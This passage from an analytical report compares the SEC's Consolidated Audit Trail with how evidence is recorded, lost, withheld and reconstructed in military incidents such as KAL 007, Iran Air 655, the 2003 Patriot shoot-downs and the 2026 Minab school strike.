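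The SEC has also allowed some gaps in the records of shares and options. Until July 2030, firms need not report offers that traders call out on exchange floors. Another exemption, until January 2028, covers brokers that trade for customers through a "representative" order of their own. If the broker's system for taking in customers' orders has no direct link to the one that executes trades, the broker need not report which customer order the representative order was for, so the daisy chain breaks inside the firm.

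The trail also does not contain the logic behind a program's decisions. Regulators would know when a program cancelled its orders, but they would have to ask its owner why.

### Costs and objections

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a 2025 budget of over $248 million. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief", as Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*.

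Much of the cost overrun came from the volume of data. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database received 154 trillion events in 2024. On those figures, each record cost less than half of what the SEC had expected. Options quotes contributed heavily to the growth because traders' computers revise them constantly. They rose from about 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

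Successive cuts reduced the 2025 budget to about $188 million and the 2026 budget to $156 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved further cost-saving measures, including a spending cap and permission to delete all data more than three years old. CAT LLC can delete market makers' options quotes after six months. These retention periods may be too short for some investigations, since the government charged Sarao almost five years after the crash. Brokers have to keep certain records for six years, but the blue-sheet system would give investigators only the completed trades. By the time anyone suspected a similar scheme in shares, CAT LLC might have deleted the cancelled orders that could prove it.

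The industry has also gone to court over who should pay for the audit trail. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 formula for sharing the costs but left the database in place, as described in Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Under the replacement, the exchanges and FINRA together pay a third, buyers' brokers a third and sellers' brokers a third. The charges to brokers end in March 2028. The American Securities Association, a trade group that brought the first case, has challenged the new formula too.

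The association also objects on privacy grounds. Randall quotes its president, Chris Iacovella, calling the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to warrantless surveillance and foreign hackers. The SEC dropped the requirement to collect social security numbers in 2020, and the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it made those changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let CAT LLC delete the customer data already collected.

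A regulator who wants a name now has to ask the broker. Blue-sheet responses include names but not the trail's account and customer codes, so the regulator has to make the request by hand. Industry groups have proposed replacing these manual requests with an electronic system based on the account codes. For reconstructing a crash, the loss of names seems acceptable, because the customer codes still show which accounts belong to the same investor, and investigators need names only for the few accounts that turn out to be important.

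In late 2025 CAT LLC asked for comments on two further changes, abolishing the customer codes and giving firms fewer chances to check their corrections, though it did not formally propose either. The New York Stock Exchange had already said it needed the codes to supervise trading. A group of brokers and technology firms also objected, and industry representatives expected regulators to send more blue-sheet requests if the codes were abolished.

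FINRA (2026) considers a consolidated trail essential but has long objected to how CAT LLC makes decisions. Each exchange has a vote, and FINRA calculated that four groups of exchanges under common ownership held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers had no vote, even though they paid much of the cost.

The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers and banks, blames this arrangement for "insular decision making" and overspending. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* calls on the SEC to run the trail itself and pay for it from the budget Congress gives it.

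The SEC has largely adopted that position. It opened a full review in April 2026, and in August Atkins announced plans to rescind Rule 613 (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). On 20 November the SEC proposed a replacement, Rule 17a-26. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or a body it chose, and Congress would fund the system. Legis1 reports that SIFMA, FINRA, Nasdaq and the exchange operator Cboe had supported public funding, although Nasdaq and Cboe also wanted every exchange to have equal access to the data. Even the American Securities Association welcomed the plan. The comment period runs until 25 January 2027, and Rule 613 remains in force for now.

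### The conditions for a shared record

Such a record depends on compulsory reporting. Exchanges and brokers that handle US shares have to report even if they would rather keep their trading secret. If they could opt out, those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to, and every order that passed through them would have a gap in its record.

The audit trail also needs a regulator with authority over everyone involved. US law lets the SEC demand records from all exchanges and brokers, and requires exchanges to make their members comply. The omission of futures, which the CFTC regulates, shows how much this authority matters. The two agencies belong to the same government and investigated the 2010 crash together, yet sixteen years later the trail still doesn't cover futures.

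Common formats make the reports comparable. Technical specifications tell firms which events to report and what to include, but FINRA CAT still accepts several file formats and has to convert them, which SEC staff say can make the data harder to process and interpret. Regulators must also be able to punish brokers for leaving wrong handover numbers in place, so that brokers have a reason to correct them. Even with these advantages, the industry took twelve years to complete the system after the SEC adopted Rule 613.

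Two rival states have no common regulator, no body they are required to join, and no authority that could penalise either of them for a false or missing report. Their engineers could agree on a common file format without trusting each other, but neither state could force the other to use it.

Rival forces also lack the cooperation that produces linkage keys in a market. Broker A puts an identifier on its order because it wants broker B to carry out the order and report back. A patrol boat's crew has no such reason to attach an identifier when it jams another vessel's radar, because it doesn't want a reply.

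A state can, however, meet all four conditions within its own armed forces. It can order every unit to keep logs in the same format, put one office in charge of the logs and discipline anyone who fails to comply. Each side could therefore link its own records as thoroughly as the CAT links those of brokers and exchanges.

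## What is recorded in a military encounter and how it is lost

To build such a record of the clash between the patrol boats, boat A's navy would have to collect data from several separate machines on board. Most were designed to help a crew fight or train and are only incidentally useful to investigators. The table shows which of the five requirements each type of record can help meet.

| Record | Contents | Holder | Requirements it can serve |
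|---|---|---|---|
| Combat-system and radar recordings | Detected objects, how the computer classified them, weapon orders | The vessel's navy | Both sides' actions, as far as the sensors reached; counterfactuals |
| Data-link messages | Positions, identities and orders that friendly units exchange | Any friendly unit that records them | Common time scale and linkage keys, within one force |
| Voice circuits | Orders, reports, radio warnings | The vessel and its headquarters; on open channels, anyone in range | Both sides' actions |
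| Operator displays | What the crew had on screen and which controls they used | The vessel's navy | One side's actions; clues to decision logic |
| Drone flight logs | Route, height, speed, commands | The operator, or whoever finds the wreck | One side's actions; common time scale, if the drone logged GPS time |
| Drone video | Whatever the camera filmed | The operator, or whoever finds the wreck | Both sides' visible actions |

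The combat system is the computer that merges data from a vessel's sensors and controls its weapons. It turns repeated radar echoes into a "track", a running estimate of one object's position and heading, and labels the track as friendly, hostile or unknown. A recording from boat B would show when its computer labelled the drone a threat and when it ordered the guns to fire. It might not show whether the computer was right, because a navy may keep only the tracks, which take up far less storage than raw radar signals. If B's processor had reported a missile where there was none, the track file would list a missile, and investigators would need the raw signal to find the error.

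These recordings also contain the inputs needed to rerun the encounter in simulation, but not the software. The navy has to save the software and its settings separately before the next update replaces them.

Data links are radio networks through which friendly units share tracks automatically. Link 16, which NATO forces use, divides transmission time into slots of less than eight milliseconds, so all the radios have to agree closely on the time. This network time can differ from true time unless one unit ties it to an outside source such as GPS. Units also use common track numbers for the objects they report. A force with such a network therefore has linkage keys and a common time scale for its own units, but not for the enemy's units, which are not on the network.

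Voice recordings can be the only evidence of what people intended, but they are a poor guide to fast events. A spoken warning takes several seconds, and the whole exchange between the boats lasted four seconds. Screen recordings show what the crew had on display, which may differ from what the computer had in memory. An investigator can use them to distinguish an operator who ignored an alert from one who had switched to another page.

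A drone can store its route, take-off and landing points, images and video, according to *Drone forensics*, a guide for police (Mistry and Sanghvi, 2021). The rest of the evidence may be in the remote controller or the phone or tablet connected to it. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics*, from a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, urges investigators to examine all these devices. After a clash at sea, B might have the wreck of the drone while A has the controller.

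### Evidence that neither force controls

Large merchant ships have to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and airliners carry transponders that do much the same. Companies and hobbyists collect these signals. International rules exempt warships, so the two patrol boats may not appear in the data, but signals from passing ships can still help align the boats' logs. Suppose a tanker's AIS message reaches both boats at almost the same instant, and A logs it at 12:00:05.120 and B at 12:00:05.190. Ignoring small receiver delays, B's clock is 70 milliseconds ahead of A's. An investigator with both logs could then correct every other time in them, using the tanker's message as a linkage key.

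Commercial satellites can show what stood where, but they photograph any one place only occasionally. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) used satellite images to study an attack on an Iranian elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. The school was undamaged in an image from 10:23 a.m., and the earliest video of smoke that Amnesty International cites appeared online at 11:49. Almost any time in that interval of nearly an hour and a half is consistent with this evidence, including 10:45, the time Iranian officials gave for the strike.

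Older satellite images showed that the school had once been inside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, but that by 2016 it had its own boundary walls and three gates. Human Rights Watch (2026) dated the inner wall to between February and September of that year. Anyone with access to commercial images could therefore have known, ten years before the strike, that the school was separate from the base.

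Investigators can identify a weapon from public video. Amnesty used footage from an Iranian news agency to identify a missile as very likely a US-made Tomahawk, based on its wings and large squared fins. But the missile in the footage hit the compound, and Amnesty could not establish whether the same type hit the school, which was 74 metres from the nearest building struck in the compound.

Video is less reliable for fast events. After the 1991 Gulf War, Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, relied heavily on 140 videos by television crews to argue that US Patriot interceptors had not destroyed a single warhead on Iraq's Scud missiles. Experts told GAO (1992), the audit office of the US Congress, that such videos could not show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit, partly because of poor image quality and a lack of depth. The camera's frame rate also matters.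 If two missiles approach each other at two kilometres a second, the distance between them changes by about 67 metres between frames at 30 frames a second, while a Patriot had to explode within a few metres of its target.

Other governments may have intercepted the radar signals and radio traffic of both forces. An intercept of A's officers planning to draw B's fire would be the best evidence of a deliberate provocation. But a government that publishes an intercept reveals which channels it can listen to, and it may publish only what helps an ally.

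### What a downed drone can reveal

A force can also recover part of its opponent's record by collecting fallen drones. Russia and Ukraine have both built and used more than a million drones, and have lost enormous numbers of them. *Sherlock Drone*, a RUSI Journal article by Kallenborn and Plichta, describes drone forensics as a new method for security and law enforcement. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) draws on that article to ask how anyone could enforce limits on autonomous weapons. Inspectors can look for the equipment that enriches uranium, but autonomy is mostly software, and on some drones it may be only a setting. Kallenborn therefore proposes examining weapons during or after their use.

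Investigators may recover flight logs, altitude data, images and video from a downed drone. They can also trace its components to their makers and reverse-engineer it, working out from the hardware and software how it operates. Reverse engineering is the most useful of these for diagnosing a clash because it is one of the few ways to learn an opponent's decision logic without the opponent's consent. Ukrainian investigators concluded from such wreckage that software had chosen the target in Zaporizhzhia.

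Kallenborn also lists signs that a drone acted without a human operator. He considers it strong evidence of autonomy if the drone appears unable to receive remote commands. But a drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch needs no control link either, although a person chose its target. Russian and Ukrainian pilots also steer some drones through a long optical fibre, so an examiner who looked only for a radio receiver could mistake one of these for an autonomous weapon.

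Reaction speed is another sign of automatic control, and sensors could record it during the fighting. People need about a fifth of a second to respond to a simple signal, so a drone that turned 50 milliseconds after a radar locked on to it must have done so automatically. This would show only that software controlled the turn, and a person might still have selected the target. A slow turn would not show whether a person or software was in control, because software can be programmed to delay.

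A large swarm suggests autonomy because people could hardly steer hundreds of drones individually. Kallenborn acknowledges that drones on pre-programmed GPS routes could look similar, so drones that adapt to events nobody could have planned for are stronger evidence. AI chips are ambiguous evidence, since they may only help a drone home in on a target that a person picked. Kallenborn regards the absence of such a chip as strong evidence against autonomy. That seems too confident, because Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack radars on its own decades ago, before these chips existed.

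A weapon's behaviour alone may not show how it was used. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology.

Military drones are also harder to examine than commercial ones. Examiners may already have reference copies of the software for popular commercial models to compare with what they find, but armed forces do not publish their software. They may also encrypt the data and fit a device that destroys the drone's electronics after a crash. The method is therefore likely to work best on cheap drones and worst on the advanced systems whose logic investigators most need to understand. Whoever finds the wreck also decides who else may examine it.

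### Accidental loss

Some data are missing because nobody arranged to record them. The US Army relied heavily on the Patriot against Scuds in 1991 but did not collect data on its performance. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target, such as Patriot fragments in a disabled Scud, for only about 9 percent of launches. Another 16 percent of engagements left weaker evidence, such as radar data showing the interceptor close to the Scud. The Patriot's project manager had claimed success against 70 percent of the Scuds, but GAO told Congress in April 1992 that the two main documents behind the claim did not support it.

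The Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" indicator, but this was a poor substitute for performance data. The computer would record a probable kill even if the interceptor's fuse went off at up to six times the required distance, with little or no chance of destroying the warhead.

Recorders also reuse their storage. The protected recorders on modern merchant ships need to keep only the last 48 hours, so a captain who sails on for three days after an incident without saving the data can lose the record of it. Recordings may also be lost when a vessel sinks or an aircraft crashes, unless the crew has sent copies elsewhere. Such losses may be accidental, but they do not affect both sides equally, since most of the surviving evidence would be B's if B had sunk A.

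Jamming can make a record's timestamps inaccurate even when the rest of the record is intact. Many military systems set their clocks by GPS, and these clocks drift when they lose the signal. A quartz clock with an error of one part in a million drifts by 3.6 milliseconds an hour, or 86 milliseconds a day, which is more than the 80 milliseconds between B's radar lock and A's jamming in the earlier example. False GPS signals are worse because they can shift a clock much further without the crew noticing.

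A record can also be wrong because it accurately copies a faulty computer's output. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced one battery's failure to intercept a Scud at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to a software problem that made its tracking less accurate the longer it ran. After more than 100 hours of continuous operation, the battery was looking in the wrong place for the incoming missile, and a log of its tracks would have contained the same error.

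### Withholding, selective release and fabrication

A government may have a complete record and refuse to release it. It often has a good reason to classify the data. A radar recording, for example, reveals how far away the radar can detect a small drone, which an enemy could exploit. But classification can also hide a blunder, and outsiders usually cannot tell which purpose it served.

Releasing part of a recording can mislead more than releasing nothing. If A published its drone's video only from the moment B's radar locked on, viewers would see a threat to the drone but not its earlier flight across the boundary. US senators tried to prevent this kind of editing in a draft defence bill that demanded the "full and unedited videos" of American strikes on alleged drug boats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026).

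Fabricated evidence can also come from outside either side's own recorders. In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odesa towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Harbour webcams showed both ships still at their moorings. Someone had faked the AIS data, and only this independent source exposed it. Physical evidence can have the same weakness. Iran's state broadcaster displayed fragments that looked like parts of a Tomahawk and said they came from the missile that hit the Minab school, but Amnesty could not verify the claim.

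A lost recording and a hidden one leave the same gap, but an inquiry should draw different conclusions from them. Suppose an investigator initially considers sides A and B equally likely to have made the first hostile move, and a recording that could settle the question survives in 70 percent of clashes. A releases nothing. If A always publishes whatever survives, the recording must have been lost by accident. That was 30 percent likely whether or not A moved first, so the investigator should still put the chance that A moved first at 50 percent.

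Now suppose A publishes a recording only when it clears A. If A moved first, nothing ever appears, and if it did not, there is still a 30 percent chance that nothing appears. The silence therefore raises the probability that A moved first to 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 77 percent. If A also withholds half the recordings that would clear it, to protect its radar secrets, the probability is about 61 percent.

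In practice, investigators seldom know these rates, but strategic withholding predictably biases an inquiry in favour of the side that withholds, whereas accidental loss mostly makes it less certain. Collecting more evidence on the same terms does not correct the bias.

Some gaps are hard to assign to either category because a government can choose not to assess a strike, and then it has no findings to withhold. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, has cut its team for limiting civilian harm from ten people to one, an official told The Intercept (2026). In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that CENTCOM had one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions in the war on Iran.

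### The Minab inquiry

That one investigation concerns the school in Minab. Iranian prosecutors' final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils, while earlier reports gave totals as high as 175. The case shows how long one side can keep its findings from outsiders, although it was not an interaction failure, because no Iranian weapon system took part in the exchange.

An unnamed American official told the Associated Press that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit (95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026). President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in March and said in June, "I don't think it was us." The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and CENTCOM has held on to it since, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In July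 a group of senators sent a letter demanding the "complete and unredacted investigation" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

In October, Bloomberg reported that the document had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold it until after the 3 November elections (relayed in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November. If the reports of a finished document are right, missing data cannot explain the delay. But one part of the evidence may never have existed, because CNN also reported that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review.

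Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from leaks. Officials have said that CENTCOM took its coordinates from an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the school as one of the compound's buildings. An analyst had reportedly questioned that entry as early as 2019, but the agency kept confirming the building as a legitimate target, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026). Leaks are selective too, and an account that blames an old database directs attention away from the officers who approved the strike.

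In September, without waiting for the Pentagon, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, partly because the school was "clearly identifiable". The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

The Pentagon reportedly also blames over-reliance on AI in its unpublished findings. US forces used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting platform, in the first day's strikes. Satellite images and videos cannot show whether Maven proposed the school as a target or merely displayed a target that analysts had approved years earlier. The American side holds the records that could show this.

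## What investigators established in five military incidents

The five main cases below date from 1983 to 2023, so governments have had longer to open their files on them than on the Minab strike. A shorter account of a 2025 encounter follows. The useful questions about each of the five are who held which records, when they released them, what changed afterwards and what is still in dispute. People made the important decisions in all five, sometimes with help from partly automated systems. The cases therefore show how inquiries work, but not how an exchange between machines would unfold in a few seconds.

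### Korean Air Lines 007, 1983

Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 bound for Seoul, left Anchorage at 13:00 UTC on 31 August 1983 with 269 people on board. It strayed north of its planned route for more than five hours and crossed Soviet territory twice, first over Kamchatka and then over Sakhalin Island. At 18:26:02 a missile from a Soviet Su-15 fighter hit the plane, killing everyone on board. These details come from the *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* of a second inquiry, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) concluded in 1993. ICAO is the United Nations agency for civil aviation, and it cannot force a government to hand over records.

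Three governments held most of the evidence. The Soviet Union had radar plots, recordings from its command centres and, from that autumn, the airliner's cockpit voice recorder and flight data recorder. The United States and Japan had intercepted the fighter pilots' radio transmissions. American and Japanese air traffic controllers had tapes of their conversations with the airliner.

In the first week, both superpowers gave accounts that conflicted with evidence they already had. On 1 September Moscow told Washington and Tokyo that an unidentified aircraft had flown on towards the Sea of Japan, and did not mention a missile. *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (Martynov, 1992), a review of the archives by a Russian foreign ministry adviser, reports that Moscow acknowledged only on 6 September that a fighter had carried out an order to "halt the flight". The Soviet government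 still maintained that the aircraft had flown without lights on a planned American spying mission.

President Reagan told congressional leaders on 4 September that there was "definite proof" of an intentional attack on a civilian aeroplane. US intelligence had concluded two days earlier that the Soviets thought they were chasing an American reconnaissance aircraft, according to letters described in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*. It is not known whether Reagan had seen that assessment.

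The American intercepts were genuine, but the first transcript contained errors. After replaying and enhancing the tape, analysts changed "I have enough time" to "They do not see me" and found that a pilot had reported firing his cannon. A senator discussed these corrections on CBS News' *Face the Nation* (1983) ten days after the shoot-down. The corrections partly supported the Soviet claim of warning shots, but the fighter pilot later told the newspaper Izvestia that his shells were armour-piercing and that he had no tracers, the glowing rounds Moscow had described. The incident also significantly shook relations between the US National Security Agency and its Japanese counterparts, according to an internal article in The Intercept's *The KAL 007 Shootdown* (2017).

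Moscow kept its own recordings secret. Martynov quotes instructions of 5 September telling the Soviet mission at the United Nations to avoid debating whether the intercepts were authentic and to dismiss them as fabricated. Later instructions told the delegation at ICAO to reject any investigation by the agency. According to documents described in The Moscow Times' *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data*, the Soviets found the flight recorder on 20 October 1983, but the Kremlin denied this for years. ICAO therefore wrote its first report, in December 1983, without it. In *Letter to Lee H. Hamilton from J. Edward Fox*, Fox, a State Department official, said he believed that nobody had ever located the "black box" and doubted that any other organisation could explain the navigational error with more certainty.

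President Boris Yeltsin released a transcript from the recorder in 1992. South Korea complained that it wanted the recorder itself, and later that year it received the two armoured containers and a copy of the cockpit tape, but not the original tapes. ICAO's governing Council reopened the inquiry on 18 December and asked every party for its materials. On 8 January 1993 Russia handed over the original tapes in Paris. French accident investigators began decoding them three days later, with representatives of Russia, the United States, Japan and South Korea taking part (ICAO, 1993). Russia also supplied its command-centre tapes and radar tracings, and the United States supplied its transcript of the intercepted radio traffic.

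#### Joining the records

The investigators had to put all these recordings on a common time scale. They matched 37 radio transmissions on the cockpit tape to the same transmissions on a tape from Tokyo, which showed that the cockpit recording began at 17:54:10. ICAO then aligned the Soviet tapes by matching the pilot's words "launch" and "target is destroyed" to the explosion on the airliner's recorders. The radio calls and the explosion served as linkage keys, although nobody had intended them to. Because the investigators had used the explosion to set the Soviet clock, they could not use that clock to check when the explosion happened.

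Investigators were also able to test whether the tapes were authentic. ICAO found that the pilots' conversations on the Soviet tapes matched those that the United States and Japan had intercepted in 1983. Any forged change to those conversations would have had to be consistent with recordings held by two other governments.

The table combines the two sides' records of the last half hour.

| Time (UTC) | Soviet records | Airliner's recorders |
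|---|---|---|
| 17:53 | Command orders the aircraft's destruction if it violates the border | |
| 17:54 to 18:15 | At 18:08 a fighter pilot sees the target from about 5 km but cannot identify it in the dark | The crew chats and jokes with the crew of another Korean airliner |
| 18:17 | An officer suggests that it might be a passenger aircraft | |
| 18:18 | The pilot reports that the target's lights are on | |
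| 18:20 to 18:23 | The pilot reports firing a burst from his cannon; command again orders destruction | The aircraft climbs from 33,000 to 35,000 feet |
| About 18:25:30 | The pilot launches two missiles | |
| 18:26:02 | | At least one missile hits |
| 18:27:46 | | Both recorders stop |

Soviet officers took the airliner's climb for an attempt to escape, which strengthened their belief that the aircraft was an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane. An RC-135 had been flying near the airliner's path earlier that night. The cockpit recording gave no sign that the crew knew a fighter was there. An investigator with only the Soviet tapes could reasonably have agreed that the climb looked evasive, and one with only the airliner's recorders would not have known why the Soviets fired.

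The flight data also showed how the aircraft had gone off course. It had held one magnetic heading so precisely that only the autopilot could have been flying it. ICAO concluded that the crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or switched it to the navigation system when the aircraft was already more than 7.5 nautical miles off its route, too far for the system to capture the track. This finding contradicted the Soviet claim that the flight was a planned intelligence mission, and gave Moscow a strong reason to keep the recorders hidden.

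#### What the recorders could not settle

Even with all these records, the inquiry could not determine whether the airliner was inside Soviet airspace when the missile hit. On the Soviet radar plot, the airliner covered about 14 nautical miles between 18:25 and 18:26, twice the distance implied by the aircraft's own flight data. According to Soviet reports, it turned right after the hit, but the plotted track turned left. The fighter pilot's recollection of his position relative to the airliner also disagreed with the plot, and the ICAO team could not establish how far away he was when he fired his cannon. The team never met him and had to rely on his newspaper interviews.

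The Council published the second report on 14 June 1993 without endorsing it. According to a telegram from the British delegation, UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993), this was because Russia and South Korea objected to different parts of the conclusions, although all four governments accepted the sections on facts and analysis. That agreement came nearly ten years after the event and relied on something close to a shared audit trail.

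Rules for civil aviation changed much sooner. ICAO published a manual on intercepting civil aircraft in 1984, and amendments to its international standards took effect in November 1986. ICAO didn't need the flight recorders for either step, because the radio intercepts showed that Soviet pilots had not tried to reach the airliner on the international distress frequency.

### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said that the plane was flying at more than 500 miles an hour, diving, and outside its usual air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash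 Found Critically Inaccurate*, the official inquiry found that the plane was flying at 400 to 475 miles an hour, climbing, and inside the corridor.

The inquiry could correct Crowe because the cruiser had recorded the evidence. Its Aegis combat system stored the position, speed and height of every aircraft it tracked, second by second, along with the transponder replies it received and the buttons its operators pressed. The navy sent the tapes to a laboratory in Virginia and recorded who handled them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty completed his report on 28 July, and the defence secretary approved it on 19 August. The report appears, with comments by two senior officers, in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

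| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 06:47 | Vincennes detects the airliner 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet |
| About 06:51 | At 28 miles, Vincennes reports a closing Iranian F-14 fighter that it intends to engage |
| About 06:52 | The aircraft reaches 20 miles; the captain decides to wait |
| 06:54:05 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 06:54:43 | They hit the airliner 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet |

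In the last half minute before the captain turned the key, a console operator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing height. Three other members of the watch also believed this, though perhaps not independently. The tapes showed that the aircraft was climbing continuously, and the operator's own display would have shown the same. The captain's large screens could not show height in real time, so he depended on an air-defence officer, who passed the reports on without checking his own console. Without the tapes, investigators might well have concluded from the four matching accounts that the aircraft was descending.

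The report of an F-14 was harder to explain. An operator using a separate control unit picked up a military identification code associated with Iranian F-14s, but only once. The ship's main radar system recorded only the airliner's civilian code. Investigators thought the operator's equipment might still have been pointed at Bandar Abbas after the airliner left, and that unusual atmospheric conditions might have carried a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there. They could not confirm this.

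Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's memories differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a threat reject information that does not fit. This is plausible because the crew was under fire and had received intelligence warnings of an Iranian attack that weekend. But it depends on the crew's later accounts, because Aegis could record which buttons people pressed but not what they believed.

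Investigators also could not tell from the tapes whether the mistake about height had made a difference. Crowe and General George Crist, who headed Central Command, had the same recordings and testimony but disagreed. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was approaching and not answering.

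#### What the American tapes left out

Fogarty's evidence came almost entirely from American ships. He asked through diplomatic channels for items that Iran was best placed to supply, including the airliner's recorders, the wreckage and the passenger list, but did not have them for the inquiry. The lack of a cockpit recording mattered most in explaining why the airliner had not answered the American warnings. Crowe had said that the aircraft ignored seven warnings, but UPI (1988) reported that a separate ICAO inquiry found those seven were sent on a military frequency the airliner could not receive. American ships sent another four on the civilian distress frequency, which the crew knew their company required them to monitor.

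Those four messages were addressed to an unidentified aircraft. Only one, from the frigate USS Sides, identified flight 655, and it came about 40 seconds before the missiles hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*. The captain turned the firing key at almost the same moment on the American timeline, although Fogarty's report puts the frigate's last warning slightly earlier. A cockpit recording might have shown whether the pilots heard the earlier calls and thought they were meant for someone else. Crowe nevertheless assumed that the pilots were not listening, and called the failure to monitor the frequency and respond "significantly negligent".

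The governments also disagreed about who had caused the confrontation. Crowe blamed Iran above all, saying its gunboats had started the fight and it had let an airliner fly into it. In 1992, however, he acknowledged on American television that Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired. Iran had already taken the United States to the International Court of Justice and set out its own version in a memorial (Islamic Republic of Iran, 1990). The two governments ended the case by agreement in February 1996, before the court ruled on the facts.

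Some changes came directly from the tapes. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that officers formally confirm important reports before the captain acted on them. Crist ordered a correction to local guidance under which crews labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A memo in the US Department of Defense file shows that the defence secretary withdrew an administrative censure Crist had imposed. ICAO issued a new edition of its interception manual in 1990, and another manual on military activities that could endanger civil aircraft.

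### The Patriot shoot-downs, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing its crew of two. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. The US Army had the Patriots' radar and console data, while the Royal Air Force had the Tornado's maintenance records and wreckage. Together, the allies held almost all the evidence an investigator could want, but Britain depended on the US for the battery's data.

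Britain's Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in May 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not reply to the battery's electronic identification query, probably because the power supply to its identification equipment had failed. The operators believed a missile was coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The battery was also working alone because its communications equipment had not arrived, so nobody outside it could correct the error.

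The board could examine the Patriot's decision logic as well as the actions taken. It found that the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, so an ordinary descending aircraft could meet them. A rival state with only its own radar data and the wreckage of its aircraft would have found this very hard to establish.

In late 2004 American investigators published a summary of their findings on the F/A-18, the case with the false missile track. In early 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the Patriots' poor electronic identification of friendly aircraft and their high degree of automation. It recommended more human oversight and better links between batteries. It also noted that with about 60 Patriot units in the field and 41,000 flights, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

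A third incident, on 24 March, is closer to the exchange between the two patrol boats. An American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it, damaging the radar but injuring nobody. The defensive radar had provoked the attack, though a human pilot decided to fire. Both units belonged to the same country, so its commanders had no reason to suspect a deliberate attack. Only summaries of the American findings are public so far, so outsiders cannot judge how to divide the blame between the software and the crews.

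### The BrahMos missile, 2022

On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian missile landed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. Pakistan's military said the next day that its radar had detected a fast-moving object near Sirsa, in India, at 6:43 p.m. The object had then turned towards Pakistan, flown about 124 kilometres through its airspace at around 40,000 feet, and crashed at 6:50 p.m. It damaged property but killed nobody. Analysts widely identified it as a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia.

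Pakistan had the radar track and the wreckage, while India had the launcher, the maintenance records and the people who had been working on it. India said nothing in public until 11 March, two days after the launch, when it blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and ordered an internal inquiry. Pakistan called for a joint inquiry, which India declined. Pakistan wanted to know why India had not warned it immediately, whether the missile could destroy itself in flight, and whether the armed forces had really been in control of the missile.

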